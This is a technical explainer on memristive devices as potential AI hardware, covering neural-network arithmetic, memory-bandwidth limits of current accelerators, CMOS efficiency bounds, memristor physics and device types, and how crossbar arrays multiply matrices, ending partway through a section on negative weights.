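# Memristive and quantum computing as hardware for AI: physics, experiments and limits

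## What AI computation demands and how CMOS chips meet it

Memristive and quantum computing use something other than today's silicon transistors to compute, and researchers have proposed both as hardware for artificial intelligence. Nearly all processors today, including the accelerators that train and run AI models, are CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) chips. CMOS technology pairs silicon transistors so that one of each pair is off when the circuit is at rest, and very little current flows except during switching. In post-CMOS hardware, the main computing element is not a CMOS transistor, though CMOS circuits may surround it. A memristive device stores a number as an electrical conductance, and a grid of these devices can multiply and add as currents pass through it. A quantum computer uses qubits, two-level quantum systems that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1.

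Memristive and quantum machines both compete with CMOS chips as hardware for AI. Memristive machines would do the arithmetic that neural networks already use, but with less energy. Quantum machines are slow at that arithmetic and could help only by replacing it with an algorithm that takes far fewer steps.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by matrices, which are large tables of learned numbers called weights (or parameters), and passes the result to the next layer. To compute one entry of the output, the chip multiplies each weight in one row of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum. Each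 of these steps is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. A matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns takes *m* × *n* MACs per vector, one for each weight.

Engineers usually count a MAC as two operations, the multiplication and the addition. If the numbers are in floating-point format, which stores a fraction and an exponent as scientific notation does, each operation is a FLOP. Engineers measure an amount of computation in FLOP and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is 10^15 FLOP/s.

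Two rules of thumb follow. Each weight takes part in about one MAC per token, so running a model with *N* parameters costs about 2*N* FLOP per token. Training costs three times that. After the forward pass, a backward pass works out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and how it depends on each layer's weights, and each of these calculations is a matrix multiplication as large as the original one. For *D* tokens of training text:

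- training ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP
- running ≈ 2 × *N* FLOP per token

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Part of each layer is divided into many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For such a model, *N* in both rules is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. The memory must still hold all the parameters.

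Take a model with 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens. Training needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and each token the finished model reads or writes needs 2 × 10^11. Use overtakes training once the model has processed 6 × 10^13 tokens, three times its training text. That is not a remote prospect for a popular model, particularly one that works as an agent: Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, cites usage data in which agents consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. (Forecasts of advanced AI state their assumptions about computing in FLOP too.)

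The rules leave out attention, the operation that compares each token with the ones before it. This omission matters little for short texts, but the computation attention requires over a whole session grows with the square of the session's length. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by Nvidia, describes agent sessions running past 400,000 tokens.

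The resources a FLOP requires depend on its precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Training once used 32 bits, then 16, and current chips also offer 8 and 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4 give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Using fewer bits shrinks a multiplier circuit more than proportionally, and each weight also takes less memory and less time to move.

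The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so TOPS/W equals trillions of operations per joule. The figure means little unless the precision is also given, because a chip rated at 15 TOPS/W in 4-bit arithmetic may reach less than 2 in 16-bit. It also depends on whether the power counted is that of the arithmetic circuits, the whole chip or the whole data center.

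### Why memory sets the pace

Chips multiply numbers well once the numbers reach their arithmetic circuits, but getting the weights there is difficult. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the design of Google's accelerators, TPUs, as a systolic array, in which the chip reads data once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units that accumulate results without writing to memory in between. At 4 bits each, 10^11 weights fill 50 gigabytes, while the fast memory on a processor holds hundreds of megabytes. The weights therefore sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and must be transferred to the processor every time it needs them.

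Computer architects describe the consequence with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

speed ≤ min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte fetched. If *I* is low, the arithmetic units wait for data, and adding more of them does not speed up the task.

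A language model's work falls on both sides of this line. In the prefill phase, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight it fetches is used for thousands of tokens. In the decode phase, which generates the output, each token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, an openly available model, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill.

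The imbalance is even worse for the example model. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, performs 35 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and reads 19.2 terabytes per second from memory. Generating one token for one user takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, or about 6 microseconds of arithmetic, while fetching 50 gigabytes from memory takes about 2,600 microseconds. The arithmetic units would be busy about 0.2% of the time.

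Companies that serve models reduce the waste by batching, which means generating text for many users at once so that one fetch of a weight serves all of them. By the same calculation, a batch of about 450 users would keep Rubin's arithmetic units fully occupied. In practice, however, each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens, which other users' requests cannot share. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that attention during text generation stays limited by bandwidth whatever the batch size. Mixture-of-experts models also benefit less from batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts and fewer of them share any one weight. According to *ThAME* (2026), a proposal for an accelerator with stacked memory, these scattered fetches of expert weights saturate the bandwidth while the computing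 units stand idle.

Increasing memory bandwidth also removes only part of the delay. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, each serving a single user. The L4, a small chip with a peak bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, reached roughly 81% of that peak, while the H100 reached 27% of its 3,350 gigabytes per second. The H100 thus had eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth but used less than four times as much. When a fast chip serves a single user, something besides peak memory bandwidth must therefore cause some of the delay.

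Moving data takes energy as well as time. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge a wire, and the energy rises with the wire's length. The wires inside a multiplier are micrometres long, while those to the memory run for millimetres or more. According to much-cited figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014, a 32-bit multiplication on a 45-nanometre chip takes about 4 picojoules, and reading 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600. Both figures have fallen since, and HBM sits much closer to the processor than the memory Horowitz considered. Even so, fetching a weight from memory for a single MAC is a poor use of energy. Memristive arrays would avoid this by computing where the weights are stored.

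*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls the current design of huge, fast processors surrounded by HBM "a mismatch to LLM Decode inference". It recommends four changes, none of which requires a new kind of computing element: high-bandwidth flash memory, processing near the memory, stacking memory and logic in three dimensions, and lower-latency links.

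### The accelerators of late 2026

NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 35 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 17.5 in 8-bit and 4 in 16-bit. It also advertises 50 PFLOP/s in 4-bit, but that figure relies on sparsity. ServeTheHome describes a 2:4 format, in which the chip keeps two of every four numbers and skips the other two because they are close enough to zero. The fair figure for comparisons is the dense one, 35 PFLOP/s, which doesn't rely on skipping numbers.

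Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t | Google TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 35 PFLOP/s (dense) | 12.6 PFLOP/s | 10.1 PFLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
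| FLOP per byte needed to reach peak | about 1,820 | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |
| Power per chip | 2,300 W (press report) | no figure given | no figure given |
| 4-bit efficiency | about 15 TOPS/W | no figure given | no figure given |

The fourth row, peak speed divided by bandwidth, shows how the memory problem shapes the designs. The 8i has a lower peak speed than the 8t but more bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's engineers made this point with a quiz at the Hot Chips conference. Of two unlabelled chips, the smaller one with six memory stacks was for training and the larger one with eight was for inference. Rubin's ratio rose shortly before the chip shipped. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the planned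 bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, about 13%, and left the arithmetic ratings unchanged.

Power is the least certain entry. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised Rubin's power by 500 watts to 2,300, which gives about 15 TOPS/W in 4-bit arithmetic, 7.6 in 8-bit and 1.7 in 16-bit. Nvidia's own figures for a whole site, 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, imply 14 TOPS/W in 4-bit. This looks a little generous, since it leaves only 200 watts per GPU for processors, networking and cooling if every GPU draws 2,300. Nvidia expects power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs under a given power limit, so the site figure presumably assumes that the GPUs do not all draw their maximum at once. For Google's chips, the only public guide is a figure of up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood.

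Google added two more chips in November, which Dotson (2026) describes in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. The TPU 8i Max has double the 8i's computing power, and the TPU 8tx is for confidential data. Google Cloud still listed all four chips as "coming soon" afterward, with Ironwood generally available. Nvidia is already shipping Rubin in volume. On December 1, a Nvidia vice-president put the rate at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, as 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Ten thousand of those GPUs, running 8-bit arithmetic at an assumed 40% of peak, would finish the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training run in about two days.

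### How far CMOS can still improve

For decades, CMOS chips became more efficient as their transistors shrank. Switching a circuit on and off uses about *CV*² of energy, where *C* is the capacitance of the transistor and its wires and *V* is the supply voltage. Under Dennard scaling, the rule that guided chip design until the mid-2000s, each generation had smaller transistors and a lower voltage. The lower voltage saved a lot of energy because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Since then, supply voltages have stayed not far below one volt, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, the leakage grows tenfold for every reduction of about 60 millivolts.

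Smaller transistors still reduce *C*, but recent gains have come mostly from other sources. Nvidia rated the H100, its leading chip of 2023, at about 990 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 700 watts, or 1.4 TOPS/W. Rubin, two generations later, reaches 1.7. The improvement in 8-bit arithmetic is larger, from 2.8 to 7.6, partly because Nvidia has devoted more of the chip to narrow formats. Users see far larger gains. Koparkar reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt on coding agents than the previous generation, GB300. Nvidia measured this on its own product at a favourable operating point, and ServeTheHome gives the range as 10 to 30 times, depending on how fast each user's text must arrive. Better transistors could not account for even a tenfold gain. The rest has to come from memory, networking, number formats and software, and a post-CMOS chip would need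 all of those too.

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A 4-bit operation on Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10^-14 joules, roughly 20 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, which narrows the gap, but it remains too wide for Landauer's limit to constrain chip design.

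CMOS will reach practical limits long before it reaches the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated an upper bound on efficiency in two ways, first from the energy that wires dissipate and then by adding up the main uses of energy in a processor optimized only for efficiency. The geometric mean of the two estimates was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 4,700 TOPS/W. They put this at roughly two hundred times the efficiency of microprocessors at the time, but each operation would still use about 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

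A bound two hundred times above the chips of 2023 implies that those chips reached about 23 TOPS/W in 4-bit arithmetic, but Rubin, a 2026 chip, reaches only 15. The H100 had no 4-bit mode, so the 2023 baseline must be a conversion. The numbers fit if the H100's 16-bit efficiency is multiplied by 16, as though energy were proportional to the square of the number of bits. Real hardware saves less. Rubin is not quite nine times faster at 4 bits than at 16. It is about 310 times short of the bound by its actual 4-bit rating, and about 170 times short if its 16-bit efficiency is converted the same way as the H100's.

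Ho and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude, so the difference between 170 and 310 is unimportant. CMOS could in principle improve by perhaps two orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how much of that improvement manufacturers can achieve at a price customers would pay. A new device that is ten times better than the chips of 2026 could still be worse than the CMOS chips on sale by the time it is ready.

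## How memristive devices store a number

The conductance of a memristive device, *G*, is the current it passes per volt. Ohm's law is *I* = *GV*, so if the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current represents their product. This only works if a circuit can set the conductance to many distinct values and read it without changing it. The device must then hold that conductance for as long as the model is in use, which most devices fail to do.

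### Chua's memristor and the Hewlett-Packard device

The word "memristor", short for memory resistor, comes from an argument about symmetry. In 1971 the engineer Leon Chua considered four quantities that describe a circuit: the current *i*, the voltage *v*, the charge *q* (the running total of the current) and the flux *φ* (the running total of the voltage). They form six pairs. Definitions link charge with current and flux with voltage. The resistor links voltage with current, the capacitor links charge with voltage, and the inductor links flux with current. That leaves charge and flux, and Chua proposed a fourth element to link them:

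d*φ* = *M*(*q*) d*q*

Dividing both sides by a small interval of time gives *v* = *M*(*q*) *i*. This is Ohm's law with a resistance *M* that depends on how much charge has passed through the element. If *M* is constant, the element is an ordinary resistor.

Nobody tied the idea to a physical device until 2008, when Strukov, Snider and colleagues, in *The missing memristor found*, applied it to a film of titanium dioxide between platinum electrodes. They worked at Hewlett-Packard (HP), and their film was 5 nanometres thick. Part of it was short of oxygen. Each oxygen vacancy, the gap where an oxygen atom should be, acts as a positive charge that a voltage can push through the film. The oxygen-poor part conducts well and the rest poorly. For a film of thickness *D* whose oxygen-poor part has thickness *w*,

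resistance = R_on × (*w*/*D*) + R_off × (1 − *w*/*D*)

where R_on is the resistance of a film that is oxygen-poor throughout, and R_off that of a film with all its oxygen. If the vacancies drift at a speed proportional to the current, *w* grows in proportion to the charge that has passed. When R_off is much larger than R_on, the resistance becomes

*M*(*q*) = R_off × (1 − *μ* R_on *q* / *D*²)

where *μ* measures how easily the vacancies move. This has the form Chua proposed. The *D*² explains why the effect matters in thin films: it is a million times stronger at a nanometre than at a micrometre. The HP group claimed the match only while *w* stays between its limits. Once the boundary reaches an electrode, the device belongs to a wider class that Chua and Kang had defined in 1976, memristive systems, whose resistance can depend on any internal state and on the current itself.

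The claim drew objections at once, some of them about terminology. Chua had reasoned by analogy with the inductor, whose flux is magnetic. Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, point out that HP's device, unlike an inductor, would work just as well in a world without magnetism. HP's researchers had already taken the opposite view in their paper, that the mathematics requires only a nonlinear relation between the integrals of current and voltage. Whether *φ* has to be a real magnetic flux is a matter of definition that no measurement can settle.

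Researchers also disagree about whether the memristor is a fundamental circuit element. Abraham (2018), in *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element*, classifies elements by what each converts into a voltage: charge for the capacitor, the rate of change of charge for the resistor, and the rate of change of that rate for the inductor. The resistor already occupies the memristor's place in this scheme. *Revisiting the Memristor Concept within Basic Circuit Theory* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by requiring a basic element to do something unique even in its simplest, linear form. Defenders of the memristor reply that the nonlinear form is what matters, because no combination of nonlinear resistors, capacitors and inductors can reproduce a nonlinear memristor. Both sides can be right because they define "fundamental" differently.

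In *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*, Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019) tested whether the resistance of real devices depends only on charge. They put a capacitor in series with a memory cell, applied a voltage pulse and let the capacitor discharge. The discharge returned all the charge that had gone through the cell, so an ideal memristor would have gone back to its starting resistance. A cell of copper and silicon dioxide returned to its initial 53 kilohms after a 0.4-volt pulse, but ended at 19.5 kilohms after a 1-volt pulse. The group also ran more than 30 tests on each of two commercial devices, and in most of them the final resistance differed from the starting resistance by over 10%.

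All the cells in these experiments belonged to one family, in which metal ions move. For tantalum oxide, the group relied on a published model of the device. Their threshold argument applies more widely, because any cell that switches only above a certain voltage will fail the test if the charge goes in above that voltage and comes back below it. *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test* (2021) later applied the test to the "Φ memristor", a device newly claimed to be ideal, which also failed.

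Chua answered with a broader definition. In Chua (2015), *Everything You Wish to Know About Memristors But Are Afraid to Ask*, a memristor is any two-terminal device whose plot of current against voltage is a loop through the origin for every periodic input with zero mean. The element he defined in 1971 is now the "ideal" class, the simplest of four. HP did find a memristor under the broader definition, but the evidence is strongly against that claim under the 1971 definition. The literature remains divided. *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*, a recent review, still credits HP with validating Chua's prediction, while *Exact solution for stationary states of a closed memristor* (2026) notes the strict definition and assigns filament-forming oxides to the broader class.

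Engineers can leave this question unsettled because they design from a device's measured response to pulses, which doesn't depend on what the device is called. An ideal memristor would be awkward to use as a memory, because every read passes some charge and would shift the stored value unless an equal and opposite pulse followed. The copper cell that failed Kim's test kept its value at 0.4 volts and changed it at 1 volt. A gap like this lets a circuit read at a low voltage and write at a high one.

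### What moves inside each device

Oxide RRAM relies on the movement of oxygen ions. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) describes a typical cell as a layer of hafnium or tantalum oxide between titanium nitride and platinum electrodes, with a total thickness of 10 to 30 nanometres. A new cell barely conducts. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* (Pyo, 2026) reports that it usually needs one forming pulse at a higher voltage than any later pulse. The pulse's electric field, which exceeds 10 million volts per centimetre, drives oxygen ions out of the oxide to the positive electrode, and the vacancies they leave form a conducting filament. A transistor or resistor in series limits the current, because too much could permanently break down the oxide.

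From then on, a reset pulse, usually of the opposite polarity, sends oxygen back into the filament and opens a gap near one electrode. A set pulse closes the gap. Stopping either process partway gives an intermediate conductance. A higher current limit during the set pulse gives a thicker filament, and a stronger reset pulse gives a wider gap. To read the cell, the circuit applies a small voltage and measures the current.

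A memristive cell has to change in nanoseconds and then stay unchanged for years. HP's simple model cannot explain this, because its vacancies take about 10 milliseconds to cross a 10-nanometre film at 1 volt. In real cells, the speed is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier an ion must cross, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, heating the filament from 300 to 600 kelvin makes ions hop about 250 million times faster, and a strong electric field also lowers the barrier. The write current supplies this heat, but the read current is too small to do so.

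Two related types of cell switch more slowly. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* gives switching times of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for cells with filaments of oxygen vacancies and about 100 microseconds for conductive-bridge cells, which grow a filament of silver or copper. Interface-type cells, which have no filament, take up to a millisecond, but their conductance changes smoothly over the whole area of the electrode, which makes intermediate values easier to set.

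Phase-change memory (PCM) works by heat alone. Its material, typically an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (Neuner, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of write. A short, strong reset pulse melts part of the material, which then cools too quickly for crystals to form. A longer, weaker set pulse anneals the material below its melting point of roughly 600°C, so crystals grow. The size of the remaining glassy region determines the conductance. Reading uses a voltage too low to heat the material noticeably.

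Electrochemical transistors, or ECRAM, have a third terminal, the gate. A pulse on the gate pushes ions such as lithium or protons through an electrolyte into a channel, where they change its conductance. The circuit reads the channel through the other two terminals, so the read current does not pass through the write path. Bernard Widrow's "memistor", a three-terminal cell he built in 1960 for an early neural network, worked on the same principle. In 2018 Tang and colleagues at IBM reported a lithium-based cell with up to 1,000 levels and gate pulses as short as 5 nanoseconds. Each pulse changed the conductance by nearly the same amount, which is rare in filament devices.

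Ferroelectric devices store a direction of electric polarization. In certain crystals, including some forms of hafnium oxide, a voltage shifts the ions slightly, and they stay shifted when the voltage is removed. A ferroelectric field-effect transistor (FeFET) has a film of such a crystal in its gate. The film's polarization attracts or repels electrons in the channel beneath, which changes the channel's conductance. Because the film consists of many small domains, switching only some of them gives intermediate conductances. In 2017, Jerry and colleagues obtained 32 conductance levels with 75-nanosecond pulses. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that FeFETs were commercialized more recently than ferroelectric memories that store the polarization in a capacitor.

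A magnetic tunnel junction stores data in the relative orientation of two magnetic layers, without moving any atoms. Electrons tunnel through a very thin insulator between the layers, and more of them get through when the layers point the same way. One layer is fixed. To write, the circuit sends a current of electrons with aligned spins through the junction, and their torque flips the other layer. A weaker current is used to read the resistance. Neuner and colleagues put the ratio between the two resistances at only between 2 and 3, compared with about 10 for oxide RRAM and often more than 100 for PCM. A standard junction has two states, so a 4-bit weight needs at least four junctions.

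### Writing a value and keeping it

The same pulse produces different conductances in different devices, and even in the same device at different times. *Ferroelectric Devices for In‐Memory and In‐Sensor Computing* attributes the variation in RRAM to random filament formation. In PCM, the variation comes from differences in the size and shape of the crystal grains. Neuner and colleagues rate RRAM as more variable than PCM.

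Circuits can set a device's conductance by trial and error, which is called write-and-verify programming. The circuit applies a pulse, reads the conductance, and applies another pulse to raise or lower it until it is within a tolerance of the target. This corrects for differences between devices because each one gets as many pulses as it needs. Pyo cites an experiment on eight-level hafnium-oxide cells in which a multi-step forming procedure cut the relative spread of the resistances by up to 80% compared with a single pulse.

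Writing weights this way takes time. If each weight needs ten one-microsecond rounds, writing 10^11 weights would take more than eleven days one at a time, or about 17 minutes a thousand at a time. That is acceptable if the chip loads a model once and then runs it for months.

Verification cannot remove errors that arise after the last pulse, such as read noise, a fluctuation in the current while the stored state stays the same. In a filament a few atoms wide, trapping one electron at a defect or moving one vacancy measurably changes the conductance. Neuner and colleagues report fluctuations of up to 10% in RRAM's high-resistance state. If every level fluctuated by 10% either way, a tenfold range of conductance would fit only about 12 non-overlapping levels, or about 3.5 bits. Cells in the low-resistance state usually fluctuate less.

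PCM also drifts. The glass that forms when the melt cools is not in its most stable arrangement, and as its atoms settle, the conductance falls according to a power law:

*G*(*t*) = *G*0 × (*t*/*t*0)^−*ν*

Here *G*0 is the conductance at time *t*0 after writing, and the exponent *ν* depends on the material and the state. It is commonly several hundredths in the glassy states. If *ν* = 0.05 and the conductance is first measured one minute after writing, 52% of it is left after a year, because a year is about 525,600 minutes and 525,600^−0.05 is 0.52. Most of the loss comes early, with 18% gone after the first hour and 30% by the end of the first day. Every tenfold increase in age reduces the remaining conductance by 11%.

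Devices drift at different rates, so the chip cannot fully correct for drift by multiplying every result by a common factor. After a year, a device with *ν* = 0.04 keeps 59% of its conductance and one with *ν* = 0.06 keeps 45%, so if their weights started out equal, the first is now 30% larger than the second. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) names drift as a cause of lost accuracy in PCM and reports that ferroelectric transistors have no significant drift, though they suffer from "imprint", a growing tendency toward one polarization.

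Because of drift, retention figures for digital memory can also mislead when applied to stored weights. Neuner and colleagues find that almost all types of device retain data for over ten years, with conductive-bridge cells the main exception. A PCM cell storing one bit can lose half its conductance and still be read correctly, because its two states often differ by a factor of 100, but the same loss would corrupt a weight stored as one of 32 levels.

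### Precision in one device and in an array

Rao and colleagues hold the record for a single device. In *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors integrated on CMOS* (2023), they set oxide RRAM cells to 2,048 distinct levels, or 11 bits, on chips from a commercial foundry, each with a 256 × 256 array. They found that much of the read noise came from incomplete conducting channels beside the main filament, where trapped electrons switched the current up and down. Small extra voltage pulses removed or completed these channels without moving the main filament much. With that noise gone, write-and-verify could set the conductance in much finer steps.

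The levels were 2 microsiemens apart and ran up to about 4,100 microsiemens. At a read voltage of 0.2 volts, a cell at the top level passes about 0.8 milliamps. If all the cells in an array of 65,536 were at that level, the cells alone would dissipate around 11 watts. That is an extreme case, but using a range wide enough for 2,048 levels throughout an array takes a lot of power.

In *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* (2024), Song and colleagues instead used several imprecise devices to store one number. Suppose the target is 0.735 and the first device lands on 0.720. The circuit measures the shortfall, 0.015, and assigns it to a second device whose current counts for a fiftieth as much, so that device's target is 0.750. If it lands on 0.760, the total is 0.7352, and the error falls from 0.015 to 0.0002. A third device can correct the remaining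 error, and so on. The group used the method to solve scientific equations to high precision on a memristor chip.

Each extra step of precision requires another device for every weight and corrects only the errors present when that device is programmed. If the first device later drifts by 1%, the total is off by about 1%, however many smaller corrections were added. "Arbitrary precision" therefore still depends on stable, low-noise devices.

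Whole arrays have much lower resolution than either record. *Exploiting Static Conductance and Dynamic Switching of Memristors for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) puts the effective resolution of practical implementations at about 5 to 8 bits, or 32 to 256 levels. That figure covers the complete calculation, including the circuits that convert between analog and digital signals, so it is not directly comparable to the 11 bits of Rao and colleagues. It is the more relevant figure for AI, and this resolution could still be useful, since accelerators already run models in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. However, a memristive device's error changes from one read to the next, unlike a digital rounding error, which is the same on every run.

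TetraMem, which counts both records among its earlier results, announced in May 2026 that it had made a multi-level RRAM chip in a 22-nanometre process and begun to validate it. The earlier devices used a 65-nanometre process. In the announcement, the company claims "high multi-level capability" for the new chip but does not give the number of levels.

### How the devices compare

| | Oxide RRAM | PCM | ECRAM | Ferroelectric transistor | Magnetic junction | Sources |
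|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in one device | 8; record 2,048 | no figure | up to 1,000 | 32 | 2 | Pyo and Rao (RRAM); Tang (ECRAM); Jerry (ferroelectric); Neuner and colleagues (magnetic) |
| Energy per write | under 1 pJ to several nJ | tens of pJ | under 1 pJ in some cells | lower than RRAM and PCM | under 1 pJ in some cells | Pyo; *Beyond Silicon* (ferroelectric) |
| Write time | 10–100 ns | 0.5 ns at the fastest | 5 ns pulse | 75 ns pulse | shorter than RRAM and PCM | *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* (RRAM, PCM); Tang; Jerry; Neuner and colleagues (magnetic) |
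| Endurance, in write cycles | 10^6–10^12 | about 10^9 | no figure | above 10^10 | 10^15 | Neuner and colleagues; *Beyond Silicon* (ferroelectric) |
| Retention of a bit | over 10 years | over 10 years | no figure | better than PCM | over 10 years | Neuner and colleagues; *Beyond Silicon* (ferroelectric) |
| Maturity | 22 nm AI chip under test | sold as memory from 2019 | laboratory | recently commercialized | mature memory | TetraMem; *Modeling and Simulating Emerging Memory Technologies* (PCM, magnetic); *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (ferroelectric) |

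The energy row is the least precise. Pyo left energy out of a similar table because published figures mix up the energy of one pulse with that of a whole operation or chip. Even these rough figures show that writing takes a lot of energy. A 30-picojoule PCM write uses as much energy as about 450 of Rubin's 4-bit operations, so it is worthwhile only if the chip uses the weight many times before changing it.

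PCM has the longest commercial record of the analog candidates, but that record is discouraging. Intel sold it as Optane memory from 2019, but *Modeling and Simulating Emerging Memory Technologies* (2025) reports that it could not compete with ordinary memory chips on cost. Prospects look better for memristive memory built into a processor. Neuner and colleagues cite production costs three to four times lower than for embedded flash, which is also hard to make in processes below 28 nanometres. Demand for such built-in memory would give foundries a reason to perfect RRAM even if no one used it for computing.

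Endurance figures need the most caution. *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* cites a survey by Lanza and colleagues in which academic claims for single oxide cells reach 10^15 cycles, while commercial RRAM offers about 10^6. The commercial figure covers a whole block of memory, which is only as reliable as its weakest cells, and an AI chip would also need whole blocks. A million cycles is ample for a chip that loads a finished model and runs it, but may be too few for training, which changes the weights repeatedly.

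## How a memristor array multiplies a matrix

A memristive device multiplies one input by one weight, and a crossbar, a grid of wires with a device at every crossing, multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step. The physics of that step is simple, but the circuits around the grid use most of the energy and chip area and cause much of the error.

### The crossbar product

Each row wire carries an input as a voltage, and each column wire collects an output as a current. The circuit applies a voltage V_i to row *i* and holds every column at zero volts. By Ohm's law, the device joining row *i* to column *j* passes a current of G_ij × V_i. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current leaving a column equals the sum of the currents entering it:

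I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

The current collected by each column is one entry of the matrix-vector product. Suppose the two rows receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the conductances are 50 and 10 microsiemens in the first row and 20 and 40 in the second. The first column collects 50 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 12 microamps, and the second collects 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6 microamps. A 512 × 512 array works the same way and performs 262,144 multiply-accumulate operations at once.

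Now suppose the devices are 3 or 4% off target, at 51.5 and 10.4 µS in the first row and 19.2 and 38.8 µS in the second. The currents become 12.22 and 5.96 µA, which are wrong by only 1.8% and 0.7% because some of the errors cancel. In a neural network, the relative error stays at a few per cent however many rows there are. If the errors in *n* products are independent, their total grows as √*n*, but the sum of the products also tends to grow only as √*n* because the products have both signs.

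The output of a real array is affected by errors in the input voltages and output currents as well as in the device conductances. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, write this output as (*G* + δ*G*)(*V* + δ*V*) + δ*I*, where the δ terms are the errors. Calibration can correct the errors that stay fixed, but not read noise.

### One multiplication from start to finish

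The rest of the computer is digital, so each array needs DACs on its rows and ADCs on its columns. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated arrays of 512 × 512 devices. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would fill 64 of these, and each of its outputs would be the sum of eight partial results. With some convenient scales, an input of 0.5 and a weight of 0.3 would go through the following steps:

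1. The DAC converts 0.5 into 0.1 volts, on a scale where an input of 1 is 0.2 volts. (Some designs vary the length of a pulse instead of its voltage.)
2. The device stores 0.3 as 30 µS, on a scale where a weight of 1 is 100 µS. It passes 3 µA.
3. The column adds the currents of its other 511 devices, for a total of, say, 48 µA.
4. An 8-bit ADC with a range of −64 to +64 µA has 256 levels, 0.5 µA apart. It outputs the number 96. It would clip any total outside the range.
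5. Digital logic converts 96 back into 48 µA and divides by 20 µA, the current that represents a product of 1. The partial result is 2.4.
6. The logic adds the partial results of the seven other arrays that hold weights for the same output.

The ADCs round eight times for each output before the logic adds the results, whereas a digital processor would keep the running sum at high precision until the end.

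### Negative weights and bit slices

About half of a network's weights are negative, but a conductance cannot be, so each weight is usually stored as the difference between the conductances of two devices. On the scale above, 0.3 becomes 30 µS in the first device and as little as possible in the second, and −0.3 is the reverse. The circuit subtracts the second device's current from the first's.

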